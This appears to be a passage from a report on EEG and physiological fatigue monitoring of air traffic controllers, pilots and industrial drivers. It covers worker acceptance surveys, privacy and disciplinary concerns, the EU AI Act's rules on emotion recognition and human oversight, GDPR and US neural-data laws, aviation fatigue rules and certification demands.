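*Air Traffic Controllers' Acceptability of Physiological and Behavioural Data Processing* (Servais, Cressonnier and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 174 people in French air traffic control. 128 were working controllers, and the rest were students, trainees or instructors. Respondents rated the acceptability of various devices and uses of data from 0 to 100.

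| Device or use of data | Median rating |
|---|---|
| Smartwatch that measures heart rate | 65 |
| Remote infrared camera that tracks the eyes | 60 |
| Chest belt that measures heart rate | 20 |
| EEG headband, helmet or medical cap | 6 (average of the medians) |
| Eye-tracking glasses | 5 |
| Webcam that estimates heart rate | 0 |
| Feedback that only the controller sees | 100 |
| Anonymous data used to improve tools | 65 |
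| Data that a superior, colleague or safety center can see | 0 |

Working controllers who had never used body sensors at work gave brain recording in general a median rating of 50 and monitoring for fatigue a median of 70, so the low rating for EEG devices was not simply an objection to recording the brain. Some respondents worried about fitting extra equipment around the headphones they already wear, and others called such devices distracting.

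The ratings for data access are a bigger problem for a safety system. An operator can receive a private prompt without anyone else seeing the reading, but a handover involves a colleague, who has to know when to take over. Controllers accepted the prompt, which is the weakest response to fatigue, but rejected the disclosure needed for a handover. They also objected to monitoring for mind wandering more than for any other state, although even a rested supervisor can miss a conflict when their mind wanders.

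Controllers need a medical certificate to work, and some feared that a recording would reveal a condition that would cost them their job. Of the 174 respondents, 126 expected monitoring to worsen their well-being at work and one expected it to help. Yet 78 percent would accept measurements in a temporary research study, although this is weak evidence of whether they would accept permanent monitoring.

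The medians also don't show how divided working controllers were. Many gave either very high or very low ratings, and age did not explain the split. The 18 controllers who had used sensors at work were generally more favorable than the others, and Servais and colleagues suggest that familiarity could increase acceptance. But people who already liked the idea may have been more likely to try the sensors.

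An earlier survey of 100 controllers and pilots, which Servais and colleagues describe, found more support for monitoring. In 2001, Dickinson and colleagues, including several of the NASA engagement-index researchers, reported that operators would accept even intrusive monitoring if they thought it useful. Their questions drew on critical incidents, which may have made the benefits more obvious than they would be on a normal shift. Older respondents were especially worried about the legal consequences of recordings.

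US airline pilots may accept a watch more readily. Strong (2020), in *Pilot Acceptance of Personal, Wearable Fatigue Monitoring Technology*, found that nearly 87 percent of surveyed pilots already wore a watch while flying, and more than 40 percent used a wearable that could monitor fatigue. Whether they intended to use one to monitor fatigue depended mainly on whether they thought it would be useful and easy to use. These results do not apply to EEG, which would require pilots to wear something new.

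Anneke Hamann, whose cockpit review is cited throughout this report, told DLR, the German Aerospace Center, that comfort mattered far more to participants than appearance. Military crews barely notice an extra sensor among their existing equipment, but airline pilots do not wear helmets. Hamann and colleagues add that pilots must be able to remove the device quickly in an evacuation, and that it must not block their view or carry a battery that could catch fire. Some newer devices have EEG sensors built into an audio headset, which could solve part of the problem.

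### Safety, privacy and discipline

The employers' strongest argument is that fatigue endangers people besides the operator. A sleeping haul truck driver can kill someone in a smaller vehicle, and airline passengers cannot judge whether their pilot is alert. Developers of the mining headband told EU-OSHA that it gives drivers a chance to deal with fatigue themselves before anyone else gets involved. Employers can also use the results to improve shift schedules, and repeated alarms may prompt a driver to seek treatment for a sleep disorder.

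Workers who accept all of this may still object to the device. An operator who gets a false alarm may have no way to prove that they were alert. If only about one alarm in ten were true, as in the earlier example, an employer who disciplined people after every alarm would be wrong about nine times in ten. Continuous monitoring can also be stressful in itself, and workers may reasonably worry that the company will someday use the data for something else.

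EU-OSHA reports that workers in the industry describe their main fear as "get tired and get fired". The headband's developer encourages employers to promise in writing not to use it against workers. The developer also identifies the most opposed workers and tries to win their trust through meetings and training. Unions sometimes help introduce the device. However, the case study relies heavily on the developer's account, so it is better evidence of what the developer recommends than of how employers behave.

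Operators may fear reporting fatigue even without a monitoring device. Lee describes discussion groups in which Australian train drivers treated "fatigue" as a taboo word. They worried that telling managers about it might lead to a mandatory medical assessment, which they saw as a threat to their jobs. An EEG alarm that triggered the same assessment would probably make them more afraid.

Acceptance also depends on the purpose of monitoring. Jacobs, Hettinger and colleagues surveyed 1,273 employed adults for *Employee acceptance of wearable technology in the workplace*. According to Servais and colleagues, workers in the survey were more willing to accept sensors for their own safety and well-being than for productivity. The mining headband can serve both purposes, because it also lets a company track where its vehicles are.

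Making the device voluntary would address some objections, but the operators who most need it might refuse. Making it mandatory would not guarantee good data either, since some workers resist by wearing it incorrectly, according to EU-OSHA. A collective agreement is a possible compromise. The Queensland Government's *Fatigue management in the Queensland mining industry* suggests greater use of fatigue detection technology, and notes that rules requiring a certain level of worker agreement can make fatigue controls harder to introduce. Workers might see these rules as a useful protection.

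US airlines can choose to join Flight Operational Quality Assurance, a program that analyzes routine flight data to find safety problems. Federal rules prevent the FAA from using the data to punish pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. This is a partial model for a fatigue program, which would need to protect operators from punishment by their employer as well as by the regulator.

### The EU AI Act

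The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation 2024/1689, restricts EEG monitoring of workers. It also requires people to oversee certain AI systems, which creates more of the supervisory work that can cause fatigue.

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 18 distinguishes emotions such as anger and amusement from physical states such as pain and fatigue. Under this recital, systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents do not count as emotion recognition. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted and don't create rules themselves, but this one makes it unlikely that the ban covers a genuine fatigue alarm. The recital doesn't mention air traffic controllers, though the same reasoning should apply to them.

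The boundary is less clear for a device that measures more than fatigue. The Act defines emotion recognition by a system's purpose, so a company that marketed the same electrodes as a test of motivation or frustration could fall under the ban. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also interpret the safety exception narrowly, so it does not cover general stress monitoring at work or burnout detection.

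A fatigue monitor that isn't banned may still count as "high-risk", a category with strict requirements for testing, documentation and oversight. Annex III of the Act includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behavior, or assigns tasks based on individual behavior or personal traits. A private fatigue prompt might not fall into this category, but a system that ranked drivers by fatigue or used their EEG to assign work would be much more likely to. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

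Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore or reverse it
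- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires organizations using such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires anyone to measure whether an overseer is alert. An overseer could meet every training requirement and still miss an anomaly after two quiet hours. An organization could reasonably treat breaks and shorter watches as part of the required support, without using EEG.

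Article 14 also does not directly cover every job in this field. Annex III lists AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, which could apply to control rooms. For aircraft and trains, the Act largely leaves the details to transport law and requires the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it writes future rules.

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as worker management, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Employers need to check the current date for their type of system. The proposal did not postpone the ban on emotion recognition at work.

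### Brain recordings as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies whether or not a monitor uses AI. It gives extra protection to data about a person's physical or mental health. A raw EEG recording can contain signs of epilepsy or a sleep disorder, so it is likely to count as health data. A single fatigue level reveals less, but it is harder to argue that it isn't health data when developers advertise that it can uncover sleep apnea.

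An employer needs a legal basis for using EEG data on fatigue, and consent is usually a weak one. Consent must be freely given, and European data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer. Other options include obligations under employment law, with suitable safeguards, and occupational medicine. The medical option requires a professional bound by secrecy to handle the data, so it is a poor fit for alerts sent to a line manager. Employers would usually also have to assess the privacy risks before starting.

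The mining headband sends only its serial number and a fatigue level over the internet, according to EU-OSHA. The employer keeps a separate list that links serial numbers to names. This protects workers if someone intercepts the transmission, but the readings are still personal data for the employer, who can connect them to a driver. The arrangement does not protect workers against misuse by the employer, which many of them fear.

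A safer design would process the EEG on the device, show the result only to the operator and delete the raw recording after a few minutes. If a serious alarm had to reach someone else, the device could send a request for relief without the underlying data. The request would still reveal that the operator might be impaired. Deleting the recording would make a false alarm harder to investigate, so the operator might want the option to save it.

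Several U.S. states have added brain data to their privacy laws. Colorado did so in 2024, but its privacy act excludes people acting as employees. Connecticut's protection for neural data, which took effect in July 2026, also excludes them. Montana added brain data to its genetic privacy law in 2025.

California's law is more useful to workers because it covers employees of larger companies. Since January 2025, the state's general privacy act has treated neural data as sensitive information. The definition covers measurements of nervous system activity but excludes information inferred from other sources, so an EEG fatigue score would probably count, while a similar score from an eye camera would not. Workers have the right to know what a company collects and, with exceptions, to have it deleted or to limit its use. The law does not prohibit employers from requiring EEG.

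The Americans with Disabilities Act may limit US employers' ability to require EEG monitoring. Under the Act, employers can require a medical examination of current employees only if it is related to the job and necessary for the business. If a court treated EEG monitoring as a medical examination, an employer would have a stronger case for requiring it of pilots than of office staff, but might still have to show that the device worked.

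UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, adopted in November 2025, warns against using brain data to monitor productivity or build profiles of employees, and calls for explicit consent and transparency. It does not legally bind governments, but it could influence future laws. A fatigue-monitoring program that shared its data with performance managers would clearly conflict with its aims.

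### How aviation manages fatigue without EEG

Aviation regulators manage fatigue mostly by limiting working hours. For US passenger airlines, Part 117 of the federal aviation regulations normally limits flights with two pilots to eight or nine hours of flying, depending on when their duty begins. Pilots must have at least ten hours of rest before duty, with an opportunity for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. They must also declare before each flight that they are fit to fly, but as Strong points out, the rules give them no concrete way to measure their fatigue.

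Airlines can also use a fatigue risk management system, in which they collect data on fatigue and adjust their operations to control it. *Cognitive fatigue assessment in operational settings* (Jahanpour, Berberian and colleagues, 2020) explains that these systems usually rely on mathematical models that predict fatigue from shift schedules, time on task and the daily rhythm of sleep. Major airlines use one of these models, SAFE, which was developed for aircrew.

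The models address sleepiness better than fatigue caused by unexpected events at work. If two controllers have the same schedule and sleep equally well, a model based only on the schedule gives both the same prediction, even if one has a quiet shift and the other spends an hour directing aircraft around a storm. Its prediction also stays the same if a controller sleeps badly because of a sick child. Jahanpour and colleagues suggest adding measurements of the individual to account for such differences.

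A fatigue risk management system could use EEG without using it as an alarm. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets global aviation standards, lists EEG sleep recordings among the methods for studying crews. An airline could record a few dozen volunteers on a new route and use the results to improve everyone's schedule. This would avoid most of the problems of daily wear, and managers would not need to see anyone's individual results.

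### What a cockpit sensor would have to prove

A pilot can wear a smartwatch for personal use because it does not control the aircraft. But the maker of a sensor connected to the cockpit's warnings or automation would have to show that the sensor works as intended in realistic conditions, does not interfere with other equipment and fails safely. European and US rules for large aircraft also require designers to minimize false and unnecessary alerts.

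The required reliability depends on what happens when the system fails. Under the standards of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a "major" failure, such as one that significantly increases the crew's workload, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure is about once in a billion hours.

If an unnecessary takeover by the automation counted as a major failure, it would have to happen less than once in 100,000 hours. The detector in the earlier example, with 84 percent specificity, produced more than nine false alarms an hour. If each one triggered a takeover, the rate would be nearly a million times too high. To show with 95 percent confidence that even a much better detector met the limit, its maker would need about 300,000 hours of representative testing without a false takeover.

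A designer could reduce this burden by having the automation take over only after the pilot failed to answer a direct call. But the system's reliability would then come mostly from the call, and pilots would not tolerate a detector that triggered nine calls an hour. A private prompt would be easier to certify because a mistaken one would have less serious consequences. Its maker would still have to show that the prompts helped pilots more than they distracted them.

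No aviation regulator appears to require EEG monitoring or to accept an EEG reading as proof that a pilot or controller is fit for duty. The same seems true of rail and workplace safety regulators. The clearest exception is the EU rule, described earlier, that accepts EEG as a reference in tests of drowsiness warnings for road vehicles. EU-OSHA lists the lack of laws requiring fatigue monitors as an obstacle to their adoption.

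### Flying with one pilot

The strongest case for monitoring pilots comes from manufacturers' proposals to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, which EASA calls extended minimum-crew operations. Airline rules in Europe and the United States still require two pilots on large passenger jets.

EASA commissioned a safety study of this idea and published the results in 2025. The study concluded that, with current cockpit designs, such flights could not be shown to be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. The risks included fatigue, undetected incapacitation and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. The resting pilot might also be slow to recover after waking. EASA has since turned to how "smart cockpit" technology could improve safety with two pilots.

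A reliable fatigue monitor would address only some of these risks, and it would have to wake the resting pilot early enough to help. EASA's position therefore gives manufacturers a reason to develop pilot monitoring, but it does not imply that an EEG headset alone could replace the second pilot.

Hamann and colleagues recommend introducing brain and eye measurements gradually. Researchers would first test them in training on the ground, then add them to the aircraft's flight recorder. Live warnings would come next, and automation that could temporarily take control would come last. Even the recording stage would need strict limits on access, since the French controllers overwhelmingly rejected letting anyone else see their data.
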